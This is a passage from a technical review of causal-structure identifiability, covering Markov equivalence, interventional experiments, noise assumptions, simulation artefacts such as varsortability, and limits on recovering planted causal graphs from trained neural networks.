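Under both mechanisms, Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if someone sets X to 1 and 0.25 if someone sets it to 0. If X and Y were both 0, the probability that Y would have been 1 had X been 1 is 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3 under Mechanism 1. Under Mechanism 2 it is 1, because Y must have been copying X. So the correct graph and probability tables do not determine this counterfactual probability.

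There are exceptions. For example, if Y always copies a fair coin X, experiments on X determine every counterfactual. With finitely many variables and values, a model has a finite number K of counterfactual probabilities, which place it at a point in a K-dimensional cube. The theorem's "almost" means that the models for which any layer collapses form a set of measure zero in the space of possible points, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over that space has probability zero of being an exception.

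The theorem extends the limits set by Markov equivalence by covering counterfactuals and by allowing hidden causes and unfaithful distributions. Once these are allowed, even a graph that is the only member of its Markov equivalence class is not the only one that fits the observations. The theorem doesn't show that observations leave every causal question open, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that modest assumptions can make many of them answerable. In a testbed, experimenters who know they planted no hidden causes can exclude generators that have them, but the other members of the Markov equivalence class remain.

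### Why random probability tables don't help

Researchers often plant a causal graph by drawing the arrows first and then filling in each probability table at random. If the random draw is continuous, it avoids accidental cancellations with probability 1, so the distribution is faithful to the graph. The independences in the data then identify the graph's Markov equivalence class, but the data cannot distinguish between graphs within that class, because each has tables that reproduce the distribution exactly.

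The refitted graph's probability tables needn't look unusual, because a random draw could have produced either them or the planted graph's tables. For example, if the planted graph X → Y has P(X=1) = 0.4, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.75 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.25, the refitted graph Y → X has P(Y=1) = 0.45, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 2/3 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 2/11.

Knowing how the experimenters drew the tables gives one more clue, but a weak one. If each probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a change of variables gives the joint table a probability density of 1 / (0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 4.17 under X → Y and 1 / (0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 4.04 under Y → X. Starting from even odds, this makes X → Y about 51% likely, even with unlimited data. Other ways of drawing the tables make the odds exactly even.

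Drawing new random tables for the same graph would change the numbers but not the class. To determine the remaining directions, the experimenters would have to restrict the form of the tables or add data from interventions.

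## Data and assumptions that fix the direction of causal arrows

Markov equivalent graphs fit observational data equally well, but they predict different results when someone intervenes to set a variable, so researchers can use data from interventions to distinguish them. Assumptions can also fix the direction of the arrows if they rule out all but one graph in an equivalence class. In a testbed, experimenters must therefore include records of interventions in the corpus or choose a generator that satisfies the assumption.

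### Directing arrows by experiment

The target of an experiment is the set of variables whose values the experimenters assign, usually at random. Assigning these values removes the arrows into those variables and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Passive observation counts as an experiment with an empty target.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, define equivalence for a list of experiments. Two causal graphs are interventionally equivalent if they can produce the same distributions in every experiment on the list, with each variable keeping the same mechanism whenever the experimenters do not set it. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that two graphs are interventionally equivalent if and only if they are Markov equivalent and, for each experiment, have the same adjacencies after the arrows into the variables it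 sets are removed.

An experiment identifies the direction of every connection between a variable it sets and one it does not. If the experimenters set Y, they cut X → Y but not Y → X, so X and Y stay adjacent only if the arrow runs from Y to X.

The theorem assumes that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment. Passive observation meets this assumption because it leaves every variable alone. Without the assumption, even the adjacencies can be uncertain. If experimenters set X at random in every record and Y does not respond, Y might cause X or have no connection to it.

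The farm example without irrigation shows how experiments narrow down a class. Altitude, rainfall, soil moisture and harvest form a chain, and observations leave four possible graphs:

```
1.  altitude → rainfall → soil moisture → harvest
2.  altitude ← rainfall → soil moisture → harvest
3.  altitude ← rainfall ← soil moisture → harvest
4.  altitude ← rainfall ← soil moisture ← harvest
```

Suppose the experimenters planted graph 1. If they randomise the harvest, soil moisture does not change, which rules out graph 4. If they then randomise soil moisture, rainfall does not change, which rules out graph 3. If they then randomise rainfall, altitude does not change, which rules out graph 2. Randomising rainfall first would have made the other two experiments unnecessary, because graph 1 is the only one in which altitude would not change.

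### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments on single variables are enough to identify any graph with N variables. In the worst case, no strategy can succeed with fewer, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. This happens when all variables are adjacent and each variable the experimenters randomise turns out to be an effect of all those they have not yet randomised. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, that the distribution is faithful to the graph, and that each experiment reveals the independences without error.

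Randomising several variables at once takes far fewer experiments than randomising one at a time. Suppose eight variables are numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises every variable with a 1 in the first position, and the second and third do the same for the second and third positions. Any two numbers differ in at least one position, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of them. Passive observation, which shows which variables are adjacent, counts as a fourth experiment, so the total is four instead of seven. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough and sometimes necessary. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

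Fewer experiments are enough if observations have already directed some of the arrows. In *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models*, Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) find the largest set of variables in the CPDAG that are each joined to every other by an undirected line. If the set has ω variables, log₂(ω) further experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary. In the farm chain ω is 2, so one experiment is enough whichever graph is true. That experiment randomises altitude and soil moisture together, because every line in the chain joins one of these two variables to a variable that is not randomised.

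The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how many experiments it requires. A single experiment could identify the right graph even in one of He and colleagues' classes with a trillion or more graphs, provided that no three variables were all connected to each other by undirected lines.

Such an experiment may have to set hundreds of variables. Hauser and Bühlmann simulated 4,000 random graphs with 10 to 40 variables, and their strategy needed the fewest experiments. But it set slightly more variables in total than a strategy that picked one variable at a time, at random, from those with an undirected line and randomised it. The extra variables matter in a laboratory but hardly at all in a testbed, where setting a variable takes one line of code.

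### Marked interventions in a training corpus

A corpus that includes interventions also needs to show which records they are. Hauser and Bühlmann accordingly pair every record with its target.

Take the graph X → Y with the probabilities from the previous section. Suppose that half the records are observations, and that in the other half the experimenters set Y by flipping a coin. Without marks, the corpus has this joint table:

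| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| X = 0 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

Any joint table of two variables fits Y → X as well as X → Y, so this one doesn't show the direction of the arrow, even though the interventions changed its numbers.

With marks, the corpus contains two distributions, and a network must learn both to reach the lowest possible loss. In the marked records, X is 1 with probability 0.4 whatever the value of Y. Under Y → X, this probability would depend on Y exactly as it does in the observational records, so the marked corpus excludes Y → X.

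The mark can serve as a third variable, M, which affects Y and is independent of X. M → Y ← X is then an unshielded collider, so the usual recovery procedure directs both arrows without any information about what M means. If the planted graph were Y → X, the variables would form the chain M → Y → X, which has no collider. To direct the arrows, the observer would then have to know that the experimenters chose the mark and that Y therefore cannot cause M.

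Marking which records come from interventions does not remove the need to assume that the other mechanisms stay the same. In an example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so survey records can show longer headaches at higher doses even though aspirin shortens them. To predict the effect of an assigned dose from the survey, Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that headaches are equally severe in both settings and respond to aspirin in the same way. If the corpus also contained marked records of people with assigned doses, it would show the effect of those doses, but the assumption would still be necessary for doses that nobody had assigned.

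### Linear models and the shape of the noise

Observations alone can determine an arrow's direction if the experimenters restrict the form of the mechanism. Suppose Y = X + E, where the noise E is independent of X and both variables have mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model in the other direction would be X = cY + F, where c is a constant and the noise F is independent of Y. Independence requires F and Y to be uncorrelated, which happens only if c = 1/2. Then F = X − Y/2 = (X − E)/2.

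If X and E are Gaussian, this reverse model works, because F and Y are then jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The model "Y has variance 2, and X is half of Y plus noise with variance 1/2" fits the data exactly as well as the planted model. Linear Gaussian models with more variables have the same problem, because their distributions depend only on means, variances and correlations, and any Markov equivalent graph can reproduce these.

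Now let X and E each be −1 or 1 with equal probability. They still have mean 0 and variance 1, but the reverse model fails:

| Y | Probability | Possible values of X | F = X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

F is always 0 when Y is −2 or 2 and never 0 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. This rules out a linear model from Y to X with independent noise, so the arrow must be X → Y. In the 1950s, Darmois and Skitovich independently proved a theorem which implies that the reverse linear model works only if X and E are both Gaussian, so the direction can be identified if either one is non-Gaussian.

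Additive-noise models extend this idea to curves. They have the form Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is again independent of X. If f is not a straight line, the direction is usually identifiable even with Gaussian noise. For example, let Y = X² + E, with X Gaussian and E small. When Y is near 0, X is also near 0, but when Y is near 4, X is near 2 or −2. The spread of X around its average depends on Y, so no model of the form X = g(Y) + F has noise F that is independent of Y.

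These restrictions shrink both the family of possible generators and the equivalence class. The wider family still includes generators with the reverse graph. In the example with −1 and 1, a table that makes X equal to 1 when Y is 2, −1 when Y is −2 and a coin flip when Y is 0 reproduces the data exactly, but it isn't a linear model with independent noise. To use this method, a testbed must have numerical variables and mechanisms of the right form, and the extractor must assume that form. Most planted graphs over tokens do not qualify, because their probability tables can take any values and tokens can't be added like numbers.

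### A known order

Knowing an order of the variables in which causes come before their effects can also fix the directions of the arrows. All graphs in a Markov equivalence class have the same adjacencies, and the order determines the direction of each adjacency, so at most one graph in the class can agree with the order.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, trained transformers with two attention layers on sequences in which each position has at most one parent, always at an earlier position. The graph is the same for every sequence, but each sequence has its own table of how a token depends on its parent. To predict the final token, a network has to estimate this table from the parent-child pairs in the sequence, which requires identifying which positions are paired. In one experiment, with sequences of 20 tokens from an alphabet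 of ten, the first-layer weights that link positions converged to the graph used to generate the data.

A proof for a simplified network shows why this happens. During training, a position's attention to each earlier position grows at a rate related to the mutual information between the two tokens. Each further step along a path loses information, so a token shares more information with its parent than with any other earlier token, and attention to the parent grows fastest.

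Nichani and colleagues note that this is a special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm for recovering tree-shaped graphs, the case where the order is already known. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can show which positions are connected but not which way the arrow points. The direction comes from the rule that arrows run forward in the sequence and from the network's design, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier ones.

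Suppose each token depends on the one before it. Apart from the final prediction, a right-to-left generator could produce the same sequences, using a table of conditional probabilities reversed by Bayes' rule. Training would then produce the same attention pattern, and an extractor that assumed the arrows run forward would get all of them backwards. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn which positions are connected, but the direction of those connections was an assumption.

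The proof covers graphs with one parent per position and a training procedure that adjusts two blocks of weights, one after the other. When positions have several parents, Nichani and colleagues constructed a solution with one attention head per parent, and found in experiments that trained transformers converge to it.

### Time series

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* applies the same idea to time series, where the order comes from the clock. It proves that the causal graph is identifiable under four main assumptions:

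- Hidden influences create no dependence between a variable and earlier values that are not its causes.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The window of past values is long enough to include every cause.
- The distribution is faithful to the graph.

Under these assumptions, and if the mechanisms are smooth enough, an earlier value directly causes a later one exactly when changing the earlier value slightly, while holding the rest of the past fixed, would change the distribution of the later value. The theorem concerns the distribution, so any model that fits the distribution well could replace a transformer.

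The experiments trained transformers to forecast simulated series and measured how strongly each forecast depended on each past value. For each variable, the extractor kept the k strongest dependencies as arrows. This method matched or beat established methods overall, and did particularly well on series with many variables, long delays or nonlinear effects. In simple linear settings, traditional methods did well with less data. Attention weights revealed little about the graph in deep transformers but were much more accurate in single-layer ones.

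Accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables rose, as the assumptions would suggest. If a storm reaches one weather station an hour before another, the first station's readings predict the second's without affecting them, so an extractor would report a false arrow between the two. Effects within a time step cause similar errors and leave the direction of arrows between simultaneous variables undetermined. In both cases, passing the transformer's graph to a traditional method designed for the problem improved the study's results.

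### Order of generation and order of mention

The order of tokens in a text may not match causal order, because a writer can mention an effect before its cause. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether language models confuse order of mention with causal order. They wrote a causal graph of 100 fictional events with names such as "event12", and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on statements about which events came first. They then measured how often the model chose the correct answer, that X causes Y, rather than that Y causes X or that neither causes the other.

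| Wording in training | Correct if the test wording puts X first | Correct if it puts Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X preceded Y | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y followed X | 0% | 100% |

Both training sets contain the same facts, but the model found the causal relation only when the test repeated the order of mention from training. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. Varying the wording helped, and reversing the order of mention in as few as 10% of the statements made the models rely on that order much less.

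With the order of mention randomised, the 7-billion-parameter model validly inferred in 77% of cases that a later event had not caused an earlier one. But the models then tended to make a different error, concluding that the earlier event had caused the later one, and the larger models did so more often. That conclusion was true of the pairs in the test, but it did not follow from the statements, because one event can precede another without causing it.

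Text can contain stronger causal information than dates, such as a statement that Y would not have happened without X. After training on such statements, the 7-billion-parameter model chose "X causes Y" only 29% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model can therefore fail to use information in its corpus that is sufficient to fix the direction of an arrow.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found effects of word order when it tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models on causal sentences. Some models did significantly worse when the effect came before the cause, especially if the sentence only implied the causal relation. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

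A testbed that relies on token order needs a generator that produces causes before effects. If the corpus describes events in sentences, the experimenters should randomise the order of mention, so that an extractor cannot succeed by checking which event comes first in the text.

### Agents that adapt to change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that a causal graph can be recovered from an agent's decisions. The agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision does not affect the environment. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping a variable, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must adapt without further training.

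Their theorem states that for almost all such tasks, the optimal decision rules under all mixtures of these interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the reward. A nearly optimal agent's decision rules determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows. For small losses of reward, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the loss.

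In the two-variable example, an agent's bet on X can reveal the direction of the arrow. Suppose the agent sees neither variable and earns a reward for guessing X correctly. If someone sets Y to 1, the probability that X is 1 stays at 0.4 under X → Y, so the agent should bet on 0. Under Y → X, that probability is 2/3, so the agent should bet on 1.

Mixtures of interventions also reveal the probabilities. Under X → Y, suppose someone sets X to 1 with probability m and otherwise sets Y to 1. The probability that X is 1 is then m + 0.4(1 − m), which passes 1/2 at m = 1/6. An observer who sees the optimal bet switch at that value of m can calculate the 0.4. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points of this kind.

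Richens and Everitt's theorem uses optimal decision rules, which are themselves information about interventions. It is therefore compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns what observations alone determine. An agent that has only observed X and Y can't know which way to bet when someone sets Y, because both causal directions fit its data. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data and the agent's assumptions do not identify the causal graph, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all the changes the theorem covers.

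The theorem applies to a testbed only if the agent performs well under interventions on every variable that matters for the reward. Predicting well on the original distribution is not enough. If the agent passes such tests, its behaviour is evidence about the graph, and the extractor doesn't have to look at its activations.

### What shuffled triplets could fix

Mohammadpour and Franke's testbed has a parent X and two children, Y¹ and Y². Without these additions, its triplets determine which variables are adjacent but not which way the arrows point. They rule out the collider Y¹ → X ← Y², because the children are independent given X. But the chains Y¹ → X → Y² and Y² → X → Y¹ fit the triplets as well as the planted fork Y¹ ← X → Y².

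The networks learned the part that the data determine. Given the parent's value, their prediction for one child did not depend on the other, apart from small errors. Switching the parent's value changed the predicted probability of a child's value by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60.

None of the other assumptions in this section would fix the direction of the arrows. All three variables take their two values equally often, so if a child copies its parent with probability 0.8, the parent also matches the child with probability 0.8. Reversing an arrow therefore leaves its probability table unchanged. Because the tokens are shuffled, their order carries no information either.

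Mohammadpour and Franke's interventions on the networks' activations don't settle the direction either. They change the network's evidence about X, and the fork and the chains prescribe the same response to evidence. Setting X in the generator is a different operation. With a copying probability of 0.8, setting X to + would give:

| Graph | Probability that Y¹ is + | Probability that Y² is + |
|---|---|---|
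| Y¹ ← X → Y² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y¹ → X → Y² | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Y¹ ← X ← Y² | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Adding marked triplets of this kind to the corpus would have determined the whole graph with one experiment, as Hauser and Bühlmann's bound predicts when no three variables are all joined to each other by undirected lines.

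## Why training cannot recover what the data leave open

Mohammadpour and Franke's triplets fit the planted fork and two chains equally well. One might still hope that a network trained on them would settle on the fork, since training often finds structure that simple statistical tests miss. A short argument shows that no network can do this reliably. It has three premises:

1. Several generators give every possible corpus the same probability.
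2. Training depends on the generator only through the corpus.
3. The extractor has access only to the trained network.

If these conditions hold, the extractor's output has the same distribution whichever of the generators the experimenters planted. If there are m such generators and the experimenters plant each equally often, the extractor will name the right one at most 1/m of the time on average.

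### The proof

Call the generators θ₁, …, θₘ, and count generators that differ only by renaming as one. Let D be the corpus, M the trained network and g a possible output of the extractor. Then

P(g | θᵢ) = Σ P(D | θᵢ) × P(M | D) × P(g | M),

where the sum runs over all corpora and all networks. P(M | D) allows for random initial weights and a random order of training examples. The equal probability of corpora makes P(D | θᵢ) the same for every i, and the other two factors do not contain θᵢ at all. So P(g | θᵢ) is the same for every i.

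Now let aᵢ be the probability that the extractor returns θᵢ. Its average success is

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m ≤ 1/m,

because the extractor returns one generator at a time, so the aᵢ add up to at most 1. If the experimenters plant the generators with unequal frequencies π₁, …, πₘ, the average success is Σ πᵢaᵢ, which is at most the largest πᵢ. An extractor reaches that ceiling by always returning the generator that they plant most often.

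The proof holds for any network architecture, corpus size or quality of training. A better network or extractor can change the individual aᵢ, but it can't make them add up to more than 1. *Guide, Not Bind* (2026), a study of methods for finding causal graphs, makes the same point about statistical estimators: when two models imply the same distribution, "the ambiguity is a property of the data".

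If two generators produce corpora with slightly different probabilities, an extractor can identify the right generator only slightly more often than chance. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two generators assign to any set of corpora. The best possible success rate, averaged over the two generators, is (1 + d)/2. If d is 0.1, for example, no extractor can average better than 55%.

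### Three graphs for the same triplets

Suppose researchers run 900 experiments with the triplets and plant each of the three graphs in 300 of them. Suppose also that their extractor returns the fork 60% of the time, one chain 20% of the time, the other chain 10% of the time, and some other graph in the remaining 10%. On average, they would get these counts:

| Planted graph | Returns Y¹ ← X → Y² | Returns Y¹ → X → Y² | Returns Y¹ ← X ← Y² | Returns another graph |
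|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y¹ ← X → Y² | **180** | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Y¹ → X → Y² | 180 | **60** | 30 | 30 |
| Y¹ ← X ← Y² | 180 | 60 | **30** | 30 |

The rows are identical because the planted graph doesn't affect the output. The correct answers, in bold, are one entry from each of the first three columns, so their sum can't exceed the total of a single row. Here they add up to 270 out of 900, or 30%. An extractor that always returned one of the three graphs would get 300 right, however often it chose each one.

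An extractor can still succeed on a particular planted graph. If researchers planted only forks, this extractor would succeed in 60% of runs, and one that always returned a fork would succeed in 100%. Such a score can come from luck, or from a bias in the extractor or the network that happens to favor the graphs the researchers planted. An extractor can also recover whatever the three graphs have in common, such as the fact that X is adjacent to both children.

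### Networks that can represent any causal model

Neural networks can approximate any function, so a large enough network could represent the planted mechanism exactly. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Causal-Neural Connection* whether this lets a network learn the mechanism from observations.

Xia and colleagues define a neural causal model, in which a separate neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables may share a random number, which then acts as a hidden common cause. They prove that for every structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model assigns the same probabilities to observations, results of interventions and counterfactuals. But they also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so for almost every causal model, some neural causal model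 assigns the same probabilities to all observations but different probabilities to the results of interventions.

Two neural causal models with opposite arrows can both reproduce the table for X and Y in the section on causal graphs. The first sets X to 1 when a random number is below 0.4, then sets Y to 1 when a second random number is below a threshold, which is 0.75 if X is 1 and 0.25 if X is 0. The second model sets Y first, with a threshold of 0.45, then sets X with a threshold of 2/3 if Y is 1 and 2/11 if Y is 0. Both have the lowest possible loss on observations. Training might favour one of them, for instance because the programmer allowed arrows only from X to Y, but it would favour the same one even if the data came from the other.

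Xia and colleagues therefore assume the causal graph. Given that graph, their algorithm checks whether observations determine the effect of an intervention and, if so, estimates it.

### Clues in the choice of probabilities

The premise that the generators give every corpus the same probability is easy to break by accident. Experimenters choose the probability tables as well as the graph, and their method may rarely or never produce the tables that an equivalent graph would need.

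When probability tables are written by hand, round numbers can hint at the causal direction. People like round numbers, so a reader would guess that the experimenters wrote 0.4, 0.75 and 0.25 for X → Y, not 0.45, 2/3 and 2/11 for Y → X. An extractor could use this clue too, but it would need several hundred thousand records to distinguish 2/11 from 0.18.

Random tables can also favour one direction. With uniform draws, this table makes X → Y only about 51% likely, but other tables are more informative. The effect's overall probability is a weighted average of two random draws, so it tends to be closer to 1/2 than the cause's. With unlimited data, the best rule is to guess that the cause is the variable whose probability is further from 1/2. Averaged over all tables, this rule is right about 61% of the time (exactly 2(1 − ln 2)).

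The experimenters can remove the clue by drawing the four entries of the joint table directly, with every possible table equally likely, and then calculating the chosen graph's probabilities from the table. This procedure treats X and Y alike, so the best possible success rate returns to 50%.

The sampling program can leave clues in a corpus of sentences too. Many programs limit the depth of derivation trees to prevent endless recursion. A four-word sentence has a shallower tree if its words form two pairs than if each phrase contains the next, so a depth limit could exclude the sentence from one grammar's corpus but not the other's.

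### Variance that grows along the causal order

The best-known clue of this kind affected years of research on causal discovery, the task of recovering causal graphs from data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) examined the linear models that researchers commonly use to test their methods, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.

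If A is the only cause of B, with weight w, then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise).

If A causes B with a weight of 1.5, and A and the noise each have a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 3.25. Researchers often draw weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of them have an absolute value above 1, and any such weight makes the effect vary more than the cause. Because of noise, some smaller weights do too. If A has no causes of its own, B has the larger variance in more than 93% of cases. Variance also accumulates along longer paths.

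Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Chance level is 0.5, but the average in their simulated graphs was above 0.94. They wrote a deliberately simple method, *sortnregress*, which sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to find each variable's causes among those earlier in that order. It performed as well as two leading methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM.

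Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 left NOTEARS and GOLEM unable to recover the planted graph or even its equivalence class. Their earlier success had come largely from the scale of the data, which in real data often depends on arbitrary choices, such as measuring distance in metres or yards. In a real dataset on proteins, varsortability was only 0.57.

In recent simulations, the scale of the variables still gave a clue to their causal order. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, October 2026) reported an average varsortability of 0.96 in linear models with up to 20 variables. On these data, sorting and regressing made fewer errors than PC and GES, two established methods that don't use the scale. After rescaling, varsortability was 0.52, and sorting and regressing was the worst method on graphs with 20 variables. The results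 of PC and GES did not change.

Roy and Karmakar also built a transformer whose fixed weights carry out the steps of a solver similar to NOTEARS. When they replayed the transformer's arithmetic on 220 datasets, it returned the same graphs as the solver, including the same mistakes. A transformer that runs a causal discovery algorithm exactly therefore has all of that algorithm's limits.

### Clues that survive rescaling

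Rescaling the finished data leaves some trace of how the experimenters drew the parameters. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, with both weights and all three noise variances equal to 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃. Rescaling does not change correlations, so the stronger one still marks the end of the chain.

The reversed chain can produce the same data only with weights of 2/3 and 1/2 and noise variances of 3, 2/3 and 1/2. If the experimenters always use a noise variance of 1, they will never generate data from that model. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald show that when weights and noise come from the same distributions for every variable, a rule based on rising correlations distinguishes a chain from its reversal more often than chance, even after rescaling.

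Later researchers changed the simulations themselves, for example by rescaling each variable as soon as the program generates it, before computing its effects. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, report that this removes the variance clue but not always a related one. In ordinary simulations, variables later in the causal order are easier to predict from all the others. Rescaling during generation largely removes this pattern in sparse graphs but reverses it in denser ones. Herman and colleagues propose another way to generate the data.

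Changing the parameters can't remove clues in the graph itself. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, count each variable's relatives. A variable's relatives are itself, its direct and indirect causes and effects, and any variable that shares a cause with it. An effect has at least as many relatives as its cause, because every relative of the cause is also a relative of the effect.

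In the farm graph with five variables, the counts are:

| Variable | Relatives |
|---|---|
| Irrigation | 3 |
| Altitude | 4 |
| Rainfall | 4 |
| Soil moisture | 5 |
| Harvest | 5 |

Sorting the variables by their number of relatives correctly puts rainfall and irrigation before soil moisture, but it doesn't order altitude and rainfall. The independences in the data also leave the direction between altitude and rainfall open. Soil moisture has more relatives than rainfall because irrigation affects soil moisture and is independent of rainfall. If the arrow ran from soil moisture to rainfall, irrigation would affect rainfall too, so irrigation and rainfall would be dependent. The independences therefore already fix the direction of every arrow from a variable with fewer relatives to one with more.

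Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the number of relatives a variable has rises along every arrow, the graph is the only member of its Markov equivalence class. In their simulations with 30 variables, sorting by the estimated number of relatives came close to the best method they tested when graphs had one or two arrows per variable, which is very common in the literature. Unlike success based on variance, this success doesn't go beyond Markov equivalence. It shows that researchers often simulate data from graphs with few equivalents, and such graphs may be less common in practice. Among published real-world graphs, the share of arrows that the number of relatives orders correctly, with ties counted as half, ranged from 0.5 to 0.96.

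### Networks that train on the answers

The premise that training depends on the generator only through the corpus fails if the experimenters also train the network on the planted graphs. In amortized causal discovery, they generate thousands of datasets from known causal models and train a network to predict the graph from the dataset. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a distribution over causal models supplies both the dataset and the graph for each training example. The trained network then predicts a graph for a new dataset in a single pass.

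In 2015, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggested that learning from examples could greatly reduce the need for explicit assumptions about the causal mechanism. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, using a transformer called CSIvA. They trained it to decide which of two variables was the cause, using 15,000 datasets with 1,500 observations each. They rescaled all the data to remove variance as a clue.

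Most versions of CSIvA made almost no errors on new datasets from the type of model they had trained on. CSIvA did about as well as a coin flip on other types of mechanism, such as nonlinear ones after training on linear ones. It was also unreliable when the noise distribution differed from the one in training.

A more direct test used two models with opposite arrows and exactly the same joint distribution. In the forward model, Y = −X + N, where X and the noise N both have skewed Gumbel distributions. In the backward model, X = ln(1 + e⁻ʸ) + Ñ, where Y has a logistic distribution and the noise Ñ is independent of Y. The forward model is the only linear one that fits the data, so someone can identify the direction if they know the mechanism is linear, but not if they also allow nonlinear mechanisms.

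CSIvA predicted the correct direction when Montagna and colleagues trained and tested it on only the forward model or only the backward model. When half the training datasets came from each, it was wrong about half the time. The datasets look the same in all three cases, so only the training labels can explain the difference. A network trained only on the forward model would predict the wrong direction for data from the backward model, because it could not distinguish that data from its training data.

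The indistinguishability argument still applies to networks trained on labelled examples, with the new dataset in place of the corpus. Such a network can learn how often each graph goes with a given kind of dataset. If 70% of the ambiguous datasets in training came from the forward model, the network's best policy is to answer "forward" for every ambiguous dataset. It would then be right 70% of the time on new ambiguous datasets with the same mix, 50% on an even mix, and never on those from the backward model alone.

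On linear Gaussian data, which also leave the causal direction open, none of the networks did better than chance.

Training on several kinds of model helped when each kind was identifiable. With a mixture of mechanisms, the error on linear and nonlinear data fell from about 0.5 to about 0.2. Mixing creates some ambiguous cases, such as the Gumbel pair, but Montagna and colleagues argue that these are a negligible share of all models of this type.

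Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a condition on the training data in *DAG-FM*, which allows four families of mechanisms, including linear ones with non-Gaussian noise and nonlinear ones with additive noise. They assume no hidden common causes, data that are faithful to the graph, and some further technical conditions. Under these assumptions, they prove that with unlimited data the planted graph almost surely has a posterior probability of 1, so a perfectly trained network would return it.

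They also trained their network on more general mechanisms, to which the theorem doesn't apply, and found that it could still identify some of the graphs. They attribute this to the random functions they used to simulate the mechanisms, which included neural networks and random forests. If so, this success depends on how the mechanisms were simulated and may not carry over to data from other sources.

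Other recent papers describe similar limits. *FoundCause* (2026) states that amortized discovery has the same limits as other methods and that its training data act as a prior. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a very wide range of causal models and do not claim that it finds a unique graph from observations alone. They compared methods by F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, on 100 simulated scenarios with named variables. The network came second to GIES, an older search method, when there were only observations, and first when the data also contained marked interventions. The interventions also raised GIES's score, from 0.70 to 0.88. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) proves that the most probable graph under its method is correct only up to interventional equivalence.

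### Extractors that receive the answer

An extractor given information beyond the trained network can also escape the 1/m bound. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, trained their probes on the hidden symbols of the planted grammar, and those labels identify which grammar to look for. If an equivalent grammar had produced the sentences, the labels would have come from that grammar instead, but the probability distribution over the network's trained weights would have been the same.

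Researchers can also give away part of the answer in less obvious ways. Clark and Fijalkow gave their algorithm the true number of hidden symbols, which would rule out any equivalent grammar with a different number. Researchers also reveal part of the answer when they try many settings for an extractor and keep the one whose output best matches the planted generator.

### A shared preference for simplicity

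Equivalent generators often differ in plausibility. An automaton that counts the 1s in a string modulo four and one that tracks only whether their number is odd can accept the same strings, but most people would guess that the experimenters planted the smaller one. If networks and extractors also prefer simple generators, the rate of recovering the planted generator could be far higher than 1/m.

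Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found a preference of this kind in trained transformers. They trained a transformer on sequences from randomly chosen Markov chains, which generate each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol (order 1) or the previous three (order 3). Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference. When they gave the transformer new sequences from an order-1 chain to continue, it predicted from the frequencies of pairs of symbols, as if it had recognised the simpler type.

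They found similar behaviour in other tasks:

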